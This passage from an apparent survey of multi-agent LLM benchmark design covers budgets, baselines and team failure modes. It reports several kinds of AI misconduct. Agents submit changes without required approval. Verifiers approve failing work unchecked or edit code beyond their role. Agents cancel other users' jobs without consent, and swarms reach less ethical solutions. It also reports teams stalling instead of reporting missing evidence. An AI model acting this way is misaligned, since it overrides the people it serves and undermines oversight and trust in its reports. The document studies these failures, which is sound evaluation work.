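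A second fault affected the workflow scores. The system failed to give the quality, security and release owners their record tables, so they had only their notes. With Claude Opus 5.5, these agents withheld their sign-off in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they withheld it in 52 runs, and in 49 of those the testing owner submitted the change anyway. Both count as workflow failures, although submitting without a required approval would usually be worse than waiting. Refusing to approve a change without the evidence is reasonable, so Claude Opus 5.5's low score partly reflects caution. Its teams could still have done better by reporting the missing records instead of waiting.

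## Setting limits on time, energy and cost

A team with unlimited time and money could complete many tasks by trial and error, so most shared-goal tasks come with a budget. The designer has to decide what to limit, how tightly, and whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole team.

### The planning problem

Suppose a team faces a list of jobs, and job j is worth v_j points. If agent i attempts job j, the attempt takes t_ij minutes, e_ij units of energy and c_ij dollars. Let x_ij be 1 if agent i attempts job j and 0 if it doesn't, and let y_j be 1 if at least one agent completes the job. The team has to choose who attempts what so as to

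maximise the sum of v_j × y_j over all jobs

subject to three limits:

- deadline: for each agent i, the sum of t_ij × x_ij over all jobs is at most D
- energy: the sum of e_ij × x_ij over all agents and jobs is at most E
- spending: the sum of c_ij × x_ij over all agents and jobs is at most C

Agents working in parallel each have the full D minutes, but their energy use and spending add up. An extra agent therefore gives the team more working time, but no more energy or money. If two agents do the same job, the team spends energy and money on it twice but earns the points only once.

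This version assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the jobs can be done in any order. When one job needs another's result, agents may have to wait for each other, and the waiting counts towards the deadline.

### Four deliveries and two robots

Two robots have to make four deliveries in 12 minutes with 13 units of energy between them. The fast robot needs 3 minutes, 4 units of energy and $2 per delivery. The slow one needs 5 minutes, 2 units and $1. They work at the same time, so the team finishes when the last robot does.

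| Fast robot | Slow robot | Time | Energy | Cost | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12 min | 16 | $8 | No, too much energy |
| 3 | 1 | 9 min | 14 | $7 | No, too much energy |
| 2 | 2 | 10 min | 12 | $6 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 15 min | 10 | $5 | No, too slow |
| 0 | 4 | 20 min | 8 | $4 | No, too slow |

Only two deliveries each will work. A spending limit of $6 would change nothing, but with $5 the team could make only three deliveries.

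Now suppose the slow robot wastes one trip on a delivery that the fast robot has already made. It has 7 minutes left for useful work, enough for one delivery, so the fast robot would have to make the other three. That would take 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16 units, and the team has only 13. If the fast robot made all four, the total would be 4 × 4 + 2 = 18. The team can therefore make at most three deliveries. The mistake lowers the score by a quarter if the score counts deliveries, or to zero if it requires all four.

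Raising the energy limit to 16 would leave room for one such mistake, but the fast robot could then make all four deliveries alone in 12 minutes, and the task would no longer need a team. Also cutting the deadline to 11 minutes prevents this. The team can still recover from a wasted trip as long as the fast robot starts its third delivery by minute 8, so the robots have to notice the mistake quickly.

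An agent should also recognise when it can no longer reach a goal, or it will waste the rest of its budget. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this skill in single agents. In its warehouse task, an agent buys and allocates stock over 24 simulated weeks, with limits on money, time and storage space. The agent has to judge whether it can still reach a target. Half of the targets are unreachable, so an agent that always expects to succeed is right only half the time.

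### Hard limits and prices

A benchmark can set a hard limit and end the run, or count it as a failure, if the team exceeds the limit. Alternatively, it can deduct points for each unit of time, energy or money the team uses.

The price can change which plan is best. Suppose the designer of the delivery task drops both limits and charges for time on top of the robots' own costs. At 50 cents a minute, two deliveries each is still the cheapest plan, at 6 + 10 × 0.50 = $11. At $2 a minute, that plan costs $26, and the cheapest is three deliveries for the fast robot and one for the slow one, at 7 + 9 × 2 = $25. Setting a price therefore means judging how much a minute is worth. A hard limit requires no such judgement, but a plan earns no credit for finishing with half the budget unspent.

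*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) combines the two by giving each task a stated budget and each action a price. One of its tests varies the budget to see whether agents choose different tools. This check is useful for any designer, because a limit isn't testing agents' planning if they behave the same way under every budget.

### Private and shared budgets

The two delivery robots share 13 units of energy. If each had its own battery with 6.5 units, the fast robot could make only one delivery and the slow one would have time for two, so the task would be impossible. Batteries of 8 and 5 units would allow the plan to work.

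A shared budget lets agents move resources to where they are most useful, but one agent can spend what another needs. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes four small teams that work one after another on a data analysis and draw on one pool of credits. Depending on the condition, agents see the full balance, only their own team's spending, or nothing. If the early teams overspend, the later ones may be unable to finish their work. A designer who wants to test planning should probably show the balance so that agents can take it into account.

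*The Energy Society* (2026) combines private energy budgets with gifts between agents. Each language-model agent uses energy for every token it generates, and larger models use more per token. Each day, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or stay idle, which uses 10 units. Only a correct solution earns energy, and an agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. This is a mixed-motive setting because donated energy comes entirely from the giver's budget.

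### Limits inside the task and the cost of running the agents

A robot's battery is part of the task, whereas the tokens, money and electricity its language model uses are resources for running the agent. A team can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by discussing a route at great length to save a little battery power.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* limits both the characters in the game and the models that control them. Each character has its own energy level and up to 10,000 steps, and the model controlling it may use up to 8,192 tokens per response. A model that uses all its tokens on reasoning produces no action and loses the turn. A round limit, like those Shu and colleagues set for AgentWorld, restricts both how much can happen in the game and how many times the models run.

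Electricity is harder to track than tokens. *ProgRouter* (2026) measures it by reading the power use of the graphics processors ten times a second, subtracting their idle use, and adding up the rest. In one set-up, the budget is a long-run average of 4,800 joules, about what a 10-watt lamp uses in eight minutes. The total includes the coordinator and the worker agents but leaves out CPUs, storage and the network.

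### Energy as part of the game: the Lux AI Challenge

In the third season of the Lux AI Challenge, a programming contest, agents spend energy, collect it and take it from their opponents. *Lux AI Season 3*, by Tao, Kumar and colleagues, presents the contest as a test of how well programs adapt to a game with changing rules. The contest dates from 2024, but researchers still use the game.

The Lux AI Challenge's *Lux AI Season 3 Specs* describes a game in which two teams of spaceships play five matches of 100 steps each on a map of 24 by 24 squares. Ships earn points by standing on certain squares near relics, and teams have to find those squares by trial and error. The team with more points wins the match, and a tie goes to the team whose ships hold more energy.

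Each ship starts with 100 units of energy and can store up to 400. Staying still uses no energy, and a move uses between 1 and 5 units, depending on the game. At 5 units per move, a new ship can travel 20 squares before it has to recharge, less than half of the 46 moves between opposite corners of the map. Ships recharge from energy fields, whose strength varies across the map.

A ship can also attack by "sapping" a nearby square, which uses 30 to 50 units of its energy and takes the same amount from every enemy ship on that square. Enemy ships on the eight surrounding squares lose either the full amount or part of it. A 40-unit attack that hits three ships on one square takes 120 units from the other team, but a miss wastes the 40 units. Ships that an attack pushes below zero energy leave the game and return later. When opposing ships end a turn on the same square, the side with less energy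 there loses its ships.

The game sets many of these numbers at random before the first match and keeps them for all five. Teams know how much energy moving and sapping use, but not how much a cloud of nebula gas drains. The drain ranges from 0 to 25 units a turn, and at 25 a new ship could run out of energy in four turns. It can therefore be worth wasting energy in the first match to learn the hidden numbers for the other four. Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, trained an agent for the game with an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about these numbers. The extra reward shrank from match to match.

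Lux tests planning with limited energy better than it tests teamwork, because a single program can control a whole fleet. Shih and colleagues, for example, built an agent that uses one network to choose every ship's action. A designer could turn the game into a test of teamwork by giving each ship its own agent, as the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge did with soldiers.

### Dividing one budget among several problems

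An agent that plans well should spend its budget where it will gain the most. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) tests whether single agents do this. It gives a model six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and one budget for all six. Three of the problems are easy, two are medium and one is hard, but the model isn't told which are which. The budget is 20% or 80% of what the same model uses on average without a limit, and is measured in tokens when the model has no tools and in actions when it does.

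To find out how well the model could have done, the researchers also run it on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, and record how often it succeeds. A program then checks every way of giving each problem one of these levels or nothing, and picks the allocation within the total budget that has the highest expected number of correct answers.

Here is a smaller example with three problems and a budget of 20:

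| Problem | Success rate with 5 | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The best division gives 10 each to A and B and nothing to C, for an expected 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 correct answers. A model that spends everything on C gets 1. Its regret is 0.8, and Wang and colleagues divide this by the best score to get the gap ratio:

gap ratio = (best score − actual score) / best score = 0.8/1.8 ≈ 44%

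The table below shows their results for programming with tools, as the average number of problems solved out of six.

| Model | Solved, 20% budget | Best division | Gap ratio | Solved, 80% budget | Best division | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 47% | 4.10 | 5.53 | 26% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 6% | 4.72 | 5.46 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 48% | 4.06 | 5.06 | 20% |
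| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 67% | 1.38 | 3.56 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4% | 4.80 | 5.53 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 37% | 4.52 | 5.08 | 11% |

A benchmark should report both the gap ratio and the score, because a low ratio doesn't guarantee a high score. With the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 had the lowest ratio but solved fewer problems than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had one of the highest ratios.

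Across all subjects and settings, the best division of tokens beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This probably overstates how badly the models plan. No model can know its success rates in advance, and a program that picks the best of many rates, each from only five runs, will tend to pick rates that were high by luck. Comparing the models with an equal split gives stronger evidence of poor planning. Without tools and with the 80% budget, splitting the tokens equally would have beaten three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and four according to its results section.

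Judging by the logs, most models with the small budget missed solvable problems mainly because they had used it on other problems. With the larger budget, the most common cause seemed to be giving up after partial progress. Models without tools tended to work through the problems in order, and all of them did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random.

Wang and colleagues then had three of the models attempt every problem once before returning to any. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and the other two models also improved at programming. But Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers think this rule helps when a first attempt shows how hard a problem is, as running a program does.

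### When every decision costs credits

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, go further and charge for everything an agent does. Their benchmark, USACOArena, has 12 problems from an American programming competition for school pupils. The problems come in four levels of difficulty, worth 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, for a maximum of 54. Agents pay credits for the tokens they use, at rates based on each model's market price, and also for hints and for testing code. The limit is:

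cost of actions + α × elapsed time ≤ 20 million credits

The designer chooses α, the weight given to time. A wrong submission adds a penalty of 100 credits, which doesn't count towards the limit but helps break ties.

Every action costs credits, but only tokens cost enough to matter. A test costs 10 credits and the most expensive hint 1,500. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent about 13.8 million credits per contest, with less than 0.1% going to hints and penalties combined. An agent could buy every kind of hint with almost no effect on its total spending, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether agents know when information is worth paying for.

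The main ranking covers single agents and sets α to zero, because commercial services respond at different speeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.0 points and GPT-5-Codex 9.4, though GPT-5-Codex had the higher best score, 29 against 19. GPT-5-Codex also used about a third as many credits and attempted fewer problems. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the credit limit in one of the contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 with the usual 20 million credits, 8.3 with 10 million and 13.0 with 40 million. From this they conclude that the model's ability, not the budget, held it back at the usual limit. But GPT-5-Codex's score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 both when the credits were halved and when they were doubled. More credits shouldn't make an agent worse, so these averages of three to five runs each are too noisy to support firm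 conclusions.

Only one experiment tests teams. Zhou and colleagues gave groups of Codex agents three strategies. A group that used as many agents in parallel as possible finished quickly but scored 3, because messages between agents used up much of the budget. A cautious group that worked step by step scored 8 in about 300 minutes. A third group, which adjusted the number of parallel agents to the remaining budget, also scored 8, in a fraction of the time. Differences of this size can arise by chance in USACOArena, so the ranking is tentative. Which of the two tied groups wins depends on α, since the group that used fewer tokens comes out ahead if time is given no weight, and the faster group does if time is weighted heavily.

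### Comparing systems fairly

A team usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a higher score may only reflect higher spending. The obvious remedy is to give both the same budget, but the winner can depend on what the budget measures. Suppose three systems solve similar problems at a steady rate:

| System | Tokens per problem | Minutes per problem | Cost per problem | Solved with 300,000 tokens | Solved in 60 minutes | Solved for $3 |
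|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large model | 10,000 | 4 | $0.20 | **30** | 15 | 15 |
| Team of large models | 30,000 | 2 | $0.60 | 10 | **30** | 5 |
| One small model | 25,000 | 6 | $0.05 | 12 | 10 | **60** |

Each system wins one of the three comparisons. The designer should limit whichever resource will be scarce in real use and record the others. For example, time matters most in an emergency, and money in routine office work.

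Token counts can mislead as a measure of cost because reading a token is cheaper than writing one. Suppose an agent writes a 500-token message and four teammates read it. The team uses 500 + 4 × 500 = 2,500 tokens. At the prices Zhou and colleagues list for GPT-5, $10 per million tokens written and $1.25 per million read, writing the message costs half a cent and the four readings together cost a quarter of a cent. The readings raise the token count fivefold but the cost by only 50%. Costs in dollars are also hard to compare over time because prices change. A benchmark should therefore publish the tokens read and written separately, along with the prices and their date.

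Elapsed time depends partly on the servers, so a benchmark that limits it should also report response times, as Schipper and colleagues do.

Wang and colleagues use a fourth standard, setting each model's budget at the same percentage of its normal token use. This puts every model under similar pressure, but the actual budgets can differ widely. GPT-5.5 normally wrote so little that its 20% budget for six abstract reasoning problems came to about 40 tokens, and it solved 0.34 of them on average. That result shows how the model performs under an extreme cut, but not how it compares with a model that had far more tokens.

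Agents can exploit anything that a limit doesn't count, whatever unit it uses. In R³-Bench's version with tools, one command counts as one action however much computing it does, so an agent could test a thousand answers with a single script. In the version without tools, some models get a second call to put their answers in the right format, and this call doesn't count toward the limit. Wang and colleagues read 300 responses from these extra calls and found no cases where the models had used them to solve problems.

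If no single budget is clearly right, the designer can plot each system's score against its cost and discard any system that another beats on both. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for four team systems that learn from practice tasks. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, its own system scored 77 and cost less per task than Meta-Team, which scored 67, and ReCreate, which scored 62. Skill-MAS cost the least but scored 36. The cost comparison leaves out the single agent, which scored 64 without any practice. If the single agent was also the cheapest, there would be little reason to run ReCreate or Skill-MAS on these questions.

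## Testing whether the team helped and why it failed

A team's score alone doesn't show whether the agents gained anything by working together. To find out, a designer can run the same task with a single agent, or with messages switched off, and compare the results. If the team does worse, the trajectories can show where it went wrong.

### Baselines that isolate teamwork

In an ordinary shared-goal task, the main baseline is one agent that does all the work. More baselines are useful when each agent works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compare four arrangements:

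| Arrangement | Number of agents | Whom each agent serves | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One | One person, who owns all the work | None |
| Coordinator | One | Everyone | None |
| Silent team | One per person | Its own person | None |
| Peer-to-peer team | One per person | Its own person | Yes |

The gap in score between the solo agent and the coordinator is the loss from serving several people instead of one. The gap between the coordinator and the peer-to-peer team is the loss from splitting the work between agents, and the gap between the peer-to-peer team and the silent team shows how much messages help. For example, when agents running on Claude Opus 5 shared a token budget, the coordinator reached 64% of the best possible score, the peer-to-peer team 30% and the silent team 7%. Splitting the work without messages lowered the score by 57 percentage points, and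 messages recovered 23 of them.

These comparisons are fair only if every arrangement gets the same instructions and the same budget. Otherwise, a team may beat a coordinator only because its instructions were better.

### TeamBench: enforcing roles with file permissions

When a team has different roles, the designer also needs to know whether each agent did its own job. Roles often exist only in the prompt, so an agent told to check the work can rewrite it instead. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the roles with file permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files or run commands. An executor can do both but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's results, then approves or rejects the work. Most of the 851 task templates come from real software bugs, and a program scores every result.

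TeamBench has two single-agent baselines. The solo agent has all the permissions, while the restricted agent has only the executor's tools and brief. The teamwork necessity index measures how much of the difference between them the team makes up:

index = (team score − restricted score) / (solo score − restricted score)

If the restricted agent scores 40, the solo agent 80 and the team 60, the index is 20/40 = 0.5, so the team recovered half of the points lost to the missing requirements. The index means little when the two single agents score almost the same, so Kim and colleagues summarise it only for tasks where those scores differ by more than 5 points out of 100.

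On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, teams beat the solo agent by an average of 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They did better on 68 of the tasks. Adding the planner raised the score by 2.4 points, but removing the verifier, which was supposed to catch mistakes, raised it by 5.5.

The average combines very different results across tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent on the 20% of tasks where the solo agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where the solo agent scored highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it does well.

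Part of this pattern may be an artefact, though, because an agent's score varies from run to run. The tasks with the lowest solo scores include some where the agent was unlucky. A second attempt, even by the same agent, would tend to do better on those tasks and worse on tasks where the first attempt was lucky. A designer can avoid this problem by running the solo agent twice, sorting the tasks by the first solo score and comparing the team's score with the second.

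To study the verifiers more closely, Kim and colleagues mixed smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI across the three roles. Verifiers gave a verdict on 1,083 submissions that failed the scoring program, and they approved 49.4% of them. The rate was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Verifiers rejected correct work less than 19% of the time. In many other runs, they never gave a verdict. Counting those runs as non-approvals lowers the 49.4% to 22.3%, which is the better estimate of how often failing work gets through.

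In the logs of 384 wrong approvals, some verifiers approved the work without opening the executor's results, others repeated the executor's claim to have finished, and some tried to fix the code themselves. In a separate experiment, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompt assigned the roles and 72 times when permissions enforced them. The pass rates did not differ significantly, so looking only at them would not have revealed this difference in behavior.

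### Which tasks suit a team

TeamBench uses one kind of team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They gave the single agent as many steps as a team had in total. In one kind of team, the agents work independently, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. This team is a useful extra baseline because it shows what a team gains from several attempts without cooperation. The other three kinds have a leader, peer-to-peer messages or both.

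The study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Kim and Liu (2026) describe an earlier version, with 180 combinations, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The table compares the average team score with the single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Work | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
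| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information online | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On Finance-Agent, teams with a leader scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a relative increase of 81% for the teams. On PlanCraft, teams of independent agents scored 17.0% and single agents 56.8%, a relative decrease of 70%.

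Judging from the logs, a team seems to help with financial questions because they often have separate parts, such as company filings and news, which agents can research at the same time. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team with a leader assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

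Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and concluded that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide at best, since single agents averaged 62.9% on WorkBench and peer-to-peer teams still did slightly better, at 66.4%. The model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

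The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a leader. These figures estimate, from the length of the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers teams give. Teams gave wrong answers only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### A swarm that searched for software flaws

Searching for security flaws suits a team because agents can look in different places, and if one agent misses something, it doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where to look.

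With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

The swarm's agents did useful work, built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. But much of the swarm's advantage may have come from the freedom to search anywhere. Measuring what the forum added would require comparing the swarm with a group of independent agents that had the same freedom.

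Anthropic found that groups of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### When each agent works for a different person

Each agent in *Worse Together* serves its own user, but all the users need the same limited resource, so the agents have mixed motives rather than a shared goal. Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 scenarios in four environments with up to five models, and turned 74 of the scenarios into a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few researchers could afford to repeat the whole study.

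The coordinator did better than the peer-to-peer team in every environment:

| Environment | What counts | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
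| Group orders and bookings | One user's request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

### The shared token budget

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers leave their agents in charge of overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens but have only 100 million between them.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Evidence for a launch decision on Monday |
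| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | For a paper, but the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Happy to drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A build in two stages | 90 million | Can wait until Friday |

All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after roughly five hours, before any job finishes. One sensible plan is to keep only Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which need 99 million tokens. The agents can message each other, and any agent can pause or cancel any job, but someone has to decide early what to cut.

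Many agents in the larger teams never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, fewer than two agents acted in a 16-agent Sonnet 5 team. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause. A designer can find this failure by counting each agent's actions. Causal collaboration effectiveness would not reveal it, because agents that do nothing don't lower the share of useful actions.

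Other agents acted too freely, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because cutting someone's jobs was better than cutting none. A benchmark that reports only the group's score would therefore reward agents for overruling people. The counts depend on Sonnet 5's judgements of whether owners had agreed, and the researchers did not check these against human judgements.

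Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value for their cost, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. But the leader also had better instructions than the coordinator, which may explain much of the gain. It was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

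### The merge queue

In the second environment, four agents each have to fix a piece of code and merge it into a shared project before a release. Each change must pass automated tests before it can be merged, and only one or two machines can run the tests. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing and the team has 105, so one change has to wait.

When teams merged two changes, the more valuable one came first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. When the agents and a leader knew the release manager's priorities and the leader dropped the last change at the start, teams reached 97% of the best plan on average.

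In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities but had no leader scored 97%. The teams lacked an agreed order of priorities, and a leader helped only if it supplied one.

### The clinic

In the third environment, urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments. An agent has to give a routine patient's slot to an urgent patient and rebook the routine patient. Teams have 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller.

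In half of the scenarios, each patient gives all the important facts in one call. In the others, the facts are spread across different calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, rings to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic. The two drugs interact, so he needs a test that day, but neither call alone shows this.

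| Model | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts lowered the success rates of the Sonnet 5 team and both GPT teams by 36 to 45 points. Opus 5 teams did about equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered, so missing information was not their main problem. They often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

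Being able to send messages did not help most teams here. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. Teams without messages could still leave notes on patients' records, which may have been enough.

Three extra instructions fixed most of the failures: do not offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, act on facts from another caller, and book the appointment before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, well above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%.

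The coordinator never received the new instructions, so this result doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. The original comparison was biased toward the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues screened the scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them. This may have exaggerated the coordinator's lead.

### Group orders and bookings

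In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip for 4 to 16 people, one of whom has a particular request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease wants two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues can spend more of the $92 budget. The test is whether the final order respects his wish.

Teams often failed because an agent placed the order before reading its messages. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had read it in only 47% to 67%. Teams honoured the request in 56% to 68% of the runs where that agent had read it, and in 19% to 36% of the runs where it had not. Some teams failed even when that agent had read the request, because agents also changed each other's choices. In 65% to 77% of runs, at least one edit went against the request.

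To test fixes, the researchers repeated runs that had failed. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so any fix has to beat those rates. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%.

### Deadlock

Agents are in deadlock when each is waiting for something that another holds. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second one.

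Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to language models. On each of up to 30 turns, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A run counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken and nobody has two, or if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough. These are the results when all five act at once and can't communicate:

| Agent | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per turn |
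|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 |

Random agents had the fewest deadlocks because they rarely all did the same thing. But three of the models served many more meals than the random agents despite deadlocking more often, so the deadlock rate alone is a poor measure of performance. Most of the differences between models are uncertain because each model had only 20 to 30 runs.

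Two small rule changes each reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate to 0%. The first was to allow three rounds of messages before each action; with only one round, the rate was still 87%. Agents can announce their plans in the first round and use later rounds to change plans that clash. The second was to tell odd-numbered agents to start with the left fork and even-numbered agents with the right. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one that doesn't get it holds nothing, so the agents can't all be holding one fork while waiting for another.

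Deadlock is easy to recognise in a trajectory because each agent holds one fork and keeps trying to take another that its neighbour won't put down. A slower version appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 agents took turns, which should have made the problem easy. They spent about 36% of their actions waiting, and 60% of runs ended in deadlock, mostly because time ran out. Designers should therefore check for long stretches without progress as well as for a circle of agents waiting for each other's forks.

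### Identical choices

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when there are many options. When Anthropic asked agents to build a game in an early version of one experiment, 18 of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic light. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

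Identical choices do more damage when agents share a resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often, but they blocked the queue when they all did so.

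Clashes caused by similarity between agents appear in the logs as many agents taking nearly the same action at nearly the same time, often before any has read a message. The designer can test for this cause by giving agents different models, starting times or background information. If the clashes mostly disappear, similarity probably caused them. Similarity can also help agents coordinate when they shouldn't, as it may have done in Anthropic's pricing game.

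### Avoiding shared work

A team can avoid clashes by hardly working together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy web game. It measured the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged, and used "code sharing" to measure how much they worked on the same files. For each file an agent worked on, code sharing is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where it wrote more.

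Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This low score means the agent worked mostly on its own.

Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but abandoned many of their changes because of conflicts. In runs with 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well at both sharing files and merging changes.

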